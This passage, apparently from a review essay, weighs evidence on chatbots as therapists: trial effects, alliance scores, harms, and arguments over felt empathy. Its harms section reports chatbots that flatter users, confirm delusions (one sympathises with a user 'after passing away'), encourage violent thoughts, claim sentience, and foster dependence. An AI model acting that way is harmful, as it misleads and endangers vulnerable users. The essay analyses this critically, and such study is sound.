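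Another problem with this method is that the trials differ in more than the chatbot. Newer trials may recruit different people, last longer or use a different comparison group, and any of these differences could produce a gap in results between older and newer chatbots. According to Yesil, the November 2026 review found that generative chatbots showed more empathy and kept people more engaged than rule-based ones, but the reviewers could not establish that the generative part was what reduced symptoms.

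Zhang's team instead compared chatbots by purpose. Those that mainly offered company and emotional support had larger effects than those that mainly helped with a task, such as completing an exercise. We would expect the opposite if chatbots were good only at the parts of therapy that need little empathy. The result fits the session ratings in which a chatbot scored better on general skills such as empathy than on CBT technique. But with only 14 trials, a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

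The most capable model in any of these head-to-head trials was GPT-4o, which is well behind the models people now use. Trials take a year or two to run and publish, so evidence about treatment will always concern older models. If understanding does matter, today's chatbots may do better than these trials suggest. But nobody can infer that from the trials themselves, because they never clearly showed that better understanding improved health.

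### Bonding with a program

Chatbots score surprisingly well on questionnaires about the working alliance. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, surveyed Woebot users within three to five days of signing up. On average, users rated the bond 3.84 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in studies of individual CBT and 3.8 in studies of group CBT, according to MobiHealthNews' *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*. Therabot's users also reported an alliance similar to the one patients report with human therapists. They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night, and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, says they almost treated the program as a friend.

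The comparison with human therapists is loose. People who disliked Woebot on the first day had probably left before the survey, and those who answered had known it for less than a week. The figures for CBT come from other studies, of people who had agreed to see a therapist in person and in many cases had reason to be more demanding. The survey also includes questions about whether the helper appreciates and respects the client, and it isn't obvious what someone means by agreeing that an app appreciates them.

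The bond seems to depend little on how much the program understands. The 2021 version of Woebot was rule-based, and it scored close to human therapists. In Campellone's trial, the version that misunderstood 31% of problems ended with the same score as the version that misunderstood 2%. The November 2026 review also found that generative chatbots had no advantage in alliance over the other conversational programs they were compared with.

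With human therapists, a good alliance goes with better outcomes, but that may be partly because a therapist needs some skill and understanding to form one. If people give a similar alliance score to a program that follows a script, that score may not predict similar outcomes. A high score shows that people are willing to work with the program, which matters because so many stop using these apps, but it doesn't measure whether the program has understood them.

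### Chatbots against human therapists

Jacobson describes Therabot's results as comparable to those of good cognitive therapy with an outpatient provider, but the figures for the two come from separate trials, and nobody randomly assigned people to one or the other. The reported effects are similar in size: Cuijpers and colleagues found 0.95 for human therapy against waiting lists, and Heinz's team reported up to 0.90 for Therabot on depression. The amount of contact was also similar, since six hours with Therabot is about as much as eight sessions with a therapist.

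The people in the two sets of trials may have differed in ways that affect the result. Someone who answers an advertisement for an AI therapy app is probably more hopeful about AI than the average patient, and may be less severely ill. Therabot's waiting group may also have been more disappointed at missing out than people waiting for a human therapist usually are, which would make Therabot's effect look larger without its users being any better off. Chance adds further uncertainty, because with 210 people the margin of error on an effect size is nearly 0.3 either way, and wider for each condition taken separately.

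A fair comparison of chatbots with therapists requires assigning people to one or the other at random, as Liana Spytska did in a Ukrainian trial published in 2025. The participants were 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in areas affected by the war. For eight weeks, half of them used a chatbot called Friend, and half saw a therapist for an hour three times a week. Depending on the questionnaire, anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapists. The therapists did better, but each woman who saw one had about 24 hours of therapy, far more than most patients ever get. And since no group went untreated, we don't know how much of the drop in anxiety the chatbot caused.

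If Spytska had found no significant difference, that would not have shown that the two treatments were equally good, because a small trial often misses a real difference. Researchers who want to show equivalence have to work the other way round:

1. Before the trial, they decide how large a difference would matter to patients, for example 0.2 standard deviations.
2. They measure the difference between the two groups and calculate its confidence interval.
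3. They conclude that the treatments are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose a chatbot and a therapist are equally effective, and a trial puts 50 people in each group. Even if the groups end with identical averages, the confidence interval for the difference will run from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the trial couldn't rule out the chatbot being worse by twice the difference that matters. The trial would need more than 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

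One trial in the review by Shao and colleagues comes fairly close to that size. Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a generative chatbot called KAI, in-person group therapy, or a waiting list, and followed them for three months after a 12-week treatment. Shao's team pooled only the comparison with the waiting list. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 330 students. Even with no dropouts, a chatbot exactly as good as group therapy would have slightly less than an even chance of passing the test above. Passing would also show only that the chatbot matched a therapist who divides her attention among a group, which is an easier standard than matching Mark's therapist.

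## Harm from a chatbot that understands only in part

Trials report average effects, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 98 out of 100 users of a chatbot improve by 0.25 standard deviations, while the other two get worse by 2. The average is still an improvement of about 0.21, which is what the November 2026 review found for depression. So the either-or claim could be true for some users even if it is false for most.

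The most plausible remaining version of the claim is that people may trust a fluent chatbot more than they should. ELIZA made mistakes constantly, but its replies rarely gave users anything to act on. A good therapist tells her clients more, but she is usually right and looks for signs that she isn't. A fluent chatbot sounds more like a therapist than ELIZA did, so people may believe it as readily as they would a therapist, even if it is wrong more often. Trust increases the harm from a wrong guess (*c* in the earlier arithmetic), because a client who trusts the helper is less likely to object.

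However, a program that only reflects what users say isn't safe either. It won't contradict a delusion or notice that someone needs an ambulance. A chatbot does worse than ELIZA only if it adds something harmful, such as agreement, advice or a declaration of love.

### Agreeing with a false belief

Suppose Mark tells a chatbot that his father despises him and that he has decided never to go home again. The chatbot replies that this sounds painful and that protecting himself is a healthy choice. It has recognized the feeling but missed that "despises" is a guess, which a CBT therapist would want to test. Mark stops visiting and loses his chance to find out whether he was right. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, and became less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

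Training a chatbot to sound warm can make this worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026) rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models on the result. They asked both the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11.9 points higher when the user also mentioned being sad. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. So warm training reduced accuracy more when users expressed sadness or a false belief, as people do in therapy.

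A delusion is a false belief that evidence doesn't shift, and under clinical guidelines, therapists should not go along with one. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, tested chatbots on ten messages written to show signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers gave the models instructions based on clinical guidelines, then checked whether each reply met a simple standard. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, and for delusions GPT-4o did so only about 45% of the time. Commercial therapy chatbots, which answered without those instructions, replied appropriately about 50% of the time overall, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists.

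In one message, the user wondered why everyone was behaving normally "when I know I'm actually dead". None of the models said that the user was alive, though all asked to hear more. ELIZA would have failed in the same way. But Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7cups, confirmed the delusion by sympathising with the user's difficult feelings "after passing away". ELIZA could not have sympathised like this, though it might have repeated the user's words.

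The same researchers tested for stigma by describing people with various conditions and asking the models questions from a survey of Americans, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, with more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than depression. These results are weaker evidence of harm than the replies. One question was whether the model would let the person marry into the family. A language model has no family, so its answer may not predict how it would treat a client.

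Delusions usually grow gradually. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a user who starts with harmless questions, begins to see patterns, looks for confirmation of them, and comes to treat the chatbot as their only confidant. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in late 2025, one a day. They wrote the messages in the voice of an isolated, sleepless man who grows suspicious of technology and eventually develops delusions involving the chatbot itself.

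DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models never treated the man's ideas as a possible sign of illness, and became more emotionally supportive as he got worse. Three newer Claude models treated the ideas as a possible sign of illness within three to six days, and soon advised him to step away from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, and the man's messages were the same whatever it said, so we can't tell whether better replies would have helped him.

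*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The study had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter everyone about as often, the 80% figure does little to explain why these 19 people came to harm.

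### Reassurance that feeds the anxiety

Betsy, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, might ask a chatbot whether her family will get ill because she touched a doorknob before making dinner. The chatbot answers kindly and correctly that this is very unlikely, but Betsy has asked a similar question ten times today. She now asks for the same reason she washes her hands, to relieve her anxiety. Like ending the doorknob exercise early, each answer brings brief relief but makes her surer that she can't cope.

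To avoid this, the chatbot would have to remember her earlier questions and know what they mean for someone with her condition. It could then point out the pattern and suggest that she try leaving this question unanswered, without needing to know what her fear feels like. ELIZA couldn't make this mistake because it has no facts to reassure her with.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this kind of pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a reply that would support most people strengthens whatever keeps a particular person ill. They had a language model play users with five kinds of vulnerability and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users prone to psychosis or mania (a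 state of extreme energy and overconfidence) and better with those who had no such vulnerability.

The chatbots caused the least concern with users who had OCD and users who mainly wanted reassurance. This is only somewhat encouraging, because no conversation lasted more than ten turns, and reassurance does harm when it is repeated over weeks. In the Stanford test, most models replied appropriately to messages about OCD only around 60% of the time. Clinicians also don't fully agree about what is concerning. When two of them rated the same exchanges in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, their scores correlated only .41.

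### Missing a risk of suicide

People don't always say directly that they are thinking about suicide. Someone who has been discussing a long job search might mention that they have stopped making plans for the spring, and later that their family would manage without them. A chatbot that takes each remark separately may offer job-hunting tips, and the person may then decide there is no point in speaking more plainly. A trained helper would ask the person directly whether they were thinking of killing themselves.

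In the Stanford test, one message mentioned a lost job and then asked a factual question whose answer could be dangerous to a suicidal person. In one reply, GPT-4o sympathised appropriately and suggested a mental health professional, but it answered the question without connecting it to the lost job. Overall, the models responded appropriately to suicidal messages about 80% of the time.

Newer models do much better on a larger test. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Most of the conversations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Many of the models were tested with several settings and instructions, making 125 versions in all.

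| Skill | Average score (out of 100) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | 99.8 | 77.0 to 100 |
| Exploring the risk | 79.9 | 22.1 to 93.1 |

Most models scored almost perfectly on judgement but were worse at finding out more about the person, including what might be protecting them. Making the models reason for longer did not, on average, improve how they handled risk.

Real people may be harder to read than these simulated ones. The researchers checked their simulated patients against 50 real conversations, but none involved anyone at risk, so the check can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients were realistic. Human judgement is also an unreliable standard here, since two clinicians rating the severity of a patient's suicide risk gave the same rating only 66% of the time.

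NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst whose parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her parents, her best friend or her human therapist, and she later died by suicide. Her case shows that a person may disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused her death, or that she would have told someone else without it.

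Other families have sued OpenAI. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against the company, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. These allegations are serious, but they do not establish what caused any death.

### Losing track in long conversations

A user might mention suicidal thoughts and get the number of a crisis line. Three weeks and hundreds of messages later, they might ask a question that is worrying only in light of that earlier message. If the chatbot no longer takes that message into account, it may answer the question as it would for any other user.

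OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A 2026 study by Kalinich and colleagues, cited in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), also found that the course of a conversation made models worse at detecting suicidal thoughts, relative to clinicians.

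In the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its replies over the next five turns were also slightly safer, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. A bad reply therefore seems to make further bad replies more likely.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, most tests stop far too early. They run for 10, 20 or 30 user messages, whereas the 19 people in the chat-log study exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages with their chatbots.

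### Encouraging dependence

Suppose Mark can't sleep and messages a chatbot instead of ringing a friend. The chatbot answers at once, keeps replying for as long as he writes, and says it is always there for him. It doesn't mention that he last saw a friend a month ago, perhaps because it doesn't have that information. He sleeps less and rings people less, which leaves him lonelier and more inclined to open the app. A therapist would see him for only an hour at a time and would probably ask about his friends.

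Some evidence suggests that chatbots prolong this themselves. In the chat logs, messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. But it is hard to tell whether the chatbot makes people lonely or lonely people turn to the chatbot. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, describe two studies that bear on this:

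- Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.
- In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the way the researchers told people to use a chatbot made no significant difference. Those who chose to use it more had worse social and emotional outcomes and were more dependent on it.

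Both results suggest that distress leads to heavy use more than heavy use leads to distress, although neither rules out that each makes the other worse. One survey found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, but researchers have not checked such questionnaires against clinical judgement. On some of the questionnaires, relying on a chatbot for work counts as dependence. Users can also suffer when a bond with a chatbot ends. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of the 58 users whom Banks and colleagues interviewed described something like grief.

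### How often it happens

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They are estimates for users active in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

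For ChatGPT, 0.15% of users is more than a million people a week. But these figures measure how many people showed signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT made worse, and many would have been in distress without it.

The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 500 people in a million have signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 400 of them and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 300 people. The detector then flags about 700 people, or 0.07%, but more than 40% of them are false alarms.

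Diel's team reviewed 119 papers to map what researchers know about harm, and found 22 types, from false information and sycophancy to the sudden shutdown of a service. All 22 came from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without measuring them, so this is a count of researchers' concerns rather than of harms observed in users. Of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented messages. Six of the seven papers on "AI psychosis" were conceptual.

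Nobody knows how often most of these harms occur or how much they hurt people. A bad reply may not hurt a user who ignores it. The team looked only for harms, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. John Torous, who co-wrote the review, has elsewhere made the same complaint about missing measurements, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

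Evidence from actual cases is limited. Hudon notes in a 2026 review that reports of psychosis and suicide come largely from journalists rather than verified clinical records. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes one study that did use clinical records. It searched thousands of patients' files and found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. This kind of search shows that such cases exist, but it would miss any patient whose psychiatrist didn't write about chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) avoids the term "AI psychosis" for the condition itself because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

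### Why these failures happen

Under the either-or claim, these failures come from partial understanding, and some fit that explanation. Diel's team report that chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that users expressed subtly than ones they stated openly. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep and is excited to discover that they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this as play and encouraged it. Understanding the user better would have helped in both cases.

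Training that rewards agreement is a separate cause of harm. Ibrahim's team found that their warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these were about as accurate as the originals or more so. The warm models had become less likely to contradict people without becoming less capable in general.

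OpenAI's results also suggest that training matters a lot. On its test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time in August 2025 and 92% after an update that October. OpenAI probably taught the model what to do, since its understanding of people is unlikely to have improved that much in two months. The company wrote the test and trained the model towards the same goals, so the improvement in real conversations may be smaller. Still, Weilnhammer's team found that newer models were generally safer, except for xAI's Grok.

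The third cause is that nobody has given the chatbot a therapist's duties. In the 30-day test, GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the man's ideas as a clinical problem from day 21, but it kept comforting him and never advised him to step away from the chatbot. A therapist who saw the same problem would arrange an earlier appointment, ring if he missed it, or send him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot that can only reply can't do these things, however well it understands him.

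Companies have begun to add such duties. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone the company may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature helps only those who sign up, and it needs human reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny review team could not keep up with disturbing messages. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised, according to Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026). Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) reports that alerts to parents also failed.

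The table gives the most likely main cause of each failure, and whether a program like ELIZA would avoid it.

| Failure | Most likely main cause | Would a program that only reflects avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | Training that rewards agreement, or weak understanding if the belief is subtle | Partly: it would neither challenge the belief nor add to it |
| Reassuring someone with OCD | Weak understanding of a pattern over time | Yes |
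| Not asking about suicide | Weak understanding in older models, missing duties in newer ones | No |
| Unsafe answers late in a conversation | Safety training that weakens as messages pile up | Yes, but it would also miss the danger |
| Dependence | Constant availability and affectionate replies | Perhaps not, since people confided in ELIZA too |

A chatbot that understands only in part can be worse for some people than a program like ELIZA, which understood nothing and mostly reflected their words back. The risk is greatest for people prone to psychosis or mania, because a chatbot may agree with them enthusiastically where ELIZA would have printed "Please go on". But much of this harm comes from how companies train chatbots and what they let them do, so companies could reduce it before chatbots understand people as well as a therapist does.

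### Human therapists also do harm

Some people get worse in therapy with human therapists. In 2018, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 18 trials of therapy for depression that reported how many people deteriorated. The median deterioration rate was 4% in therapy and 11% in control groups. Therapy seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes, though it may have harmed some of the 4%. Crawford and colleagues (2016) surveyed 14,587 people in England and Wales, and about 5% said that psychological treatment had had lasting bad effects on them. In the 1980 drinking study, clients of some of the least empathic counsellors also did worse than people given a book.

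Rates of getting worse are similar for programs without a therapist. In a 2018 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, 5.8% of people using unguided internet CBT got worse, compared with 9.1% of controls. There is no equally good figure for generative chatbots. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who showed signs of suicidal intent in one week, so it can't be compared with the 4% of patients who got worse over a course of treatment.

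A fair comparison would need several figures:

1. The share of chatbot users who get worse by a set amount on a standard questionnaire, including those who stop using the chatbot.
2. The same share among similar people who see a therapist, and among people who get no help, with chance deciding who gets what.
3. Separate counts of suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and hospital admissions, per person and per month of use.
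4. All of these for the people who actually use chatbots, not only those whom a trial would accept.

Trials leave out many of the people at greatest risk. The Therabot trial, for example, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Many people who use ChatGPT for support have no therapist, so for them the relevant comparison is with no help or a waiting list.

The trials would also have to be much larger. A trial needs about 550 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 4% to 8%, and about 1,900 per group for a rise from 4% to 6%. In the Therabot trial, 106 people used the chatbot. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. A trial would probably never detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so finding it would require linking chatbot companies' records with medical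 records, with users' consent.

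## Whether the empathy has to be felt

The either-or claim uses "understanding" to mean both how well the helper grasps what Mark means and whether anyone is there who cares. If a chatbot had answered his sentence about Christmas with "It's as if he doesn't think of acting as a job," the reply would have been accurate, but nobody would have cared whether it helped him. A friend might have cared a great deal that he was unhappy, but missed the point and offered him a loan. Better models may be better at grasping what a client means. But if therapy requires someone who cares, then Weizenbaum was right that a chatbot's ability is irrelevant.

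Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that today's chatbots feel nothing. They disagree about whether it matters.

### Attention and the wish to help

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI in medical care is impossible, immoral or both. The paper accepts that a machine may become good at mentalizing, but psychopaths can also read people well without caring whether they hurt them.

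They describe three ways in which a clinician's empathy helps patients. First, patients often hint at a problem before they describe it fully. Someone might mention anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and give the rest of the story only if the doctor seems to notice the worry. Second, patients follow treatment more faithfully if they trust the doctor, and they tend to trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. Third, cancer patients who felt their doctor empathized with them at diagnosis coped better afterwards.

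In each case, though, the benefit comes from the patient's impression of the doctor. A doctor who had merely learned to look worried might get the same results. Even Montemayor and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the provider of empathy "needs no qualitative states", so in their view Mark's therapist would not have to feel his shame, or anything else in particular. She would still have to follow his shifts of emotion closely, and to do so because she wants to help.

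Their remaining objection is that an AI system has no wish to help, so it can help only by accident. But its makers trained it to give helpful replies, so "accident" seems the wrong word. A calculator also gives correct answers without any wish to. Motive matters more when the usual treatment isn't working. A therapist who wants Mark to recover may notice after six weeks that the thought records aren't helping, ask a colleague for advice and try something else. A chatbot will do this only if its training or its designers have prepared it to. That is a good reason to want a person involved, but it is a concern about how reliable the help is, which trials can measure.

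### Empathy as something scarce

Perry argues that human empathy is valuable because it takes time and emotional energy. People have limited amounts of both and save most of them for those they are close to, so receiving someone's empathy is a sign that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing to be warm, and it would be just as warm to anyone else. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that another person's empathy changes what we expect from them later. If a friend sits up with Mark after a bad audition, he learns that he can probably ring her after the next one.

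This argument applies less well to therapists. Mark's therapist is paid to see him and stops when the hour is up, so her attention is weaker evidence that he matters to her than a friend's would be. It is still some evidence, because she could do the job with less care.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) told people whether a human or an AI had written each reply and asked how much effort they thought had gone into it. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more heard they felt, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. That supports Perry's view. But in all four studies, people thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have been judging the finished text, or answering as if the AI were a person. Either way, people respond to signs of effort,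 which a program can produce.

Caring doesn't guarantee a good reply, either. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to support a chatbot that was playing someone in trouble, for instance after losing a job. The participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. About 22% of their messages did something that guides to empathic listening warn against, such as giving unsolicited advice. People's ratings of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they did. However, a language model did the scoring, and people might try harder with a real friend.

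### Being understood by another mind

Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025), in *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, have a more specific reason to think that the helper must be a person. On their theory, therapy works mainly by building epistemic trust, a willingness to learn from what someone else tells you. It goes roughly like this:

1. People are wary of what others tell them about themselves and the world. Those whom other people have neglected or hurt are often much warier.
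2. When a client feels that the therapist has really grasped her story, she takes it as a sign that the therapist is worth learning from.
3. She becomes willing to consider new ideas about herself and other people.
4. She tries these ideas outside therapy. If the people around her respond well, the change lasts.

Yirmiya and Fonagy think a chatbot can't earn this trust because it has no goodwill. They also think clients learn by being curious about the therapist's mind, including how the therapist sees them, until the two share a view of the problem. A chatbot has no comparable mind to be curious about.

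But the second step depends on the client feeling understood, and people do feel understood by programs. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which people trusted an AI more after the researchers led them to see it as benevolent. A chatbot might therefore make a client open to learning from it without deserving her trust. This is one of their main worries about survivors of trauma, who may swing between trusting nobody and trusting too easily. Such a client might find a chatbot's sympathy creepy, or accept its guesses about her as fact.

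The fourth step is harder to do without a person. A client who finds her therapist reliable learns that at least one human being can be, which a reliable chatbot can't show her because it is software. Yirmiya and Fonagy leave open whether imagining a mind behind the chatbot could still be useful practice. Their evidence for the theory as a whole is early and consists partly of preliminary analyses of psychodynamic sessions.

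They make a similar point about mistakes. When Paula told her therapist "no", the therapist could listen and make amends, and Paula could find out that disagreeing had done no damage. She could correct a chatbot too, but she would not learn whether another person can bear to hear that they are wrong.

### The therapist's own reactions

*Beyond the black box* (2025) makes a psychodynamic argument that the therapist's feelings have a practical use. It describes Rebecca, a 29-year-old graphic designer who came to therapy after her fourth failed relationship. She began to copy her therapist's clothes and way of speaking, and sent gifts and a stream of emails. The therapist became foggy and withdrawn in sessions, and eventually recognized this as a reaction to being crowded. The therapist then described the difficulty of leaving room for two separate people as a problem they shared. Rebecca gradually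 came to see the therapist as someone close to her but distinct.

By this argument, a chatbot would have missed the clue because it would not have felt crowded. It would have accepted Rebecca's compliments, answered at any hour and never needed space, so she would have had no practice coping with someone else's limits.

The first half of this is less convincing than the second. A program could detect copied phrases and dozens of messages a day from the text alone, without feeling anything. Designers could also limit its hours. But Rebecca had difficulty seeing other people as separate from herself, and a program that imposes limits still has no needs of its own for her to respect. The chatbot half of the story is hypothetical. The therapist who wrote it concedes that the prediction may come from a lack of imagination, and that an AI might help Rebecca in some way therapists can't foresee.

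The argument also relies heavily on the therapist and client being in the same room. That can't be essential for CBT, because in the trials pooled by Hedman-Lagerlöf and colleagues, guided internet treatment worked about as well as in-person treatment. However, those trials provide little evidence about a client like Rebecca.

### The case for the client's experience

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether the machine can have empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that feeling cared for and understood could improve people's lives, whatever the source. Co-author Paul Bloom is a well-known critic of human empathy, and part of the paper's case is that people are unreliable at it because they tire, avoid strangers' troubles and favour their own group. In the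 researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT showed none of these failings.

They also cite research finding that people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person because they feared its judgement less, and that people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. The absence of a person may be an advantage when someone confesses something for the first time. Mark, for example, might type that he envies his brother long before he could say it to anyone's face.

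Some of the immediate effects are large. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies to an account of verbal harassment and rated how able they felt to cope. The average rating was 5.45 after replies from language models and 3.83 after replies from human experts, a difference of 1.15 standard deviations. The gap in well-being ratings was similar.

The argument is weakest where it infers that clients who feel better after a reply will get better. Garfinkel's students felt understood even though the answers they got were random, and the smokers who found a chatbot more empathic were no more likely to try to quit. The client's experience may be what makes therapy effective, but that experience includes more than comfort. It may also include being contradicted, or doing something frightening and getting through it.

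The argument for judging empathy by its effects is stronger as a reply to people who define empathy so that a machine can't have it. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring AI to feel them too holds it to a stricter standard than the one for clinicians.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that patients can rightly expect mutual recognition from a clinician, with each treating the other as a person, and that this is more basic than empathy. This objection is about what we owe to people who are ill, so it would still apply even if chatbots cured them.

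### What happens when people know

It makes a difference who people think wrote the words, so the words can't be all that matters. The difference is fairly small where researchers have published a clear figure.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. They showed participants AI-written replies and told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the same replies more empathic and supportive when they believed the author was human. They also rated a supposedly human reply lower the more they suspected that its author had used AI to edit it.

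In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants read medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI, with about 350 people per label. Those who saw the human label rated the advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than those who saw the AI label did (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). By the earlier formula, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 58% of the time. Advice with the mixed label was rated no more empathic than advice with the AI label, so clients may also find a therapist's messages less empathic if they are told a chatbot helped draft them.

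In one study of therapy transcripts, changing the labels reversed which excerpts raters preferred. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 84 graduate students of clinical psychology rated three excerpts from real sessions and three written by a version of ChatGPT. The students preferred the AI's excerpts when the sources were hidden, but preferred the ones labeled human when the researchers swapped the labels. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the students preferred the real therapists' excerpts. By then the students had reason to feel tricked, and as trainee therapists they had a stake in the result.

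These raters were judging replies to somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation of their own and get a reply to it. The researchers varied who wrote the reply and who the participants thought had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans did, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025).

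Wenger and colleagues used only truthful labels and let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply. The last column shows the AI's lead on a seven-point scale, which measured overall quality in the first study and how heard people felt in the others.

| Participants | Situations | Authors of the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Imagined | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
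| 196 students | Imagined | Research assistants | 58% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Imagined, half of them happy | Crisis responders, and others picked for their empathy | 62% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults | Their own | Members of the public | 58% | 0.26 |

People tended to choose a human over the AI, but they rated the AI's replies higher. However, they rated only replies from a source they had chosen, so those who most disliked the idea of AI rated few or none of its replies. The AI's replies also didn't reliably score higher than good human replies on how authentic they seemed or how connected people felt to the writer.

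These results are consistent if, when people know which text the AI wrote, its lead equals the advantage of its wording minus the penalty for being labeled as AI. The average advantage in blind comparisons is 0.54 standard deviations, so with a penalty of 0.27 the AI would still lead by 0.27. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different kinds of text. The advantage shrinks when the human writers are better, as in the third study above, and the AI could then easily fall behind them.

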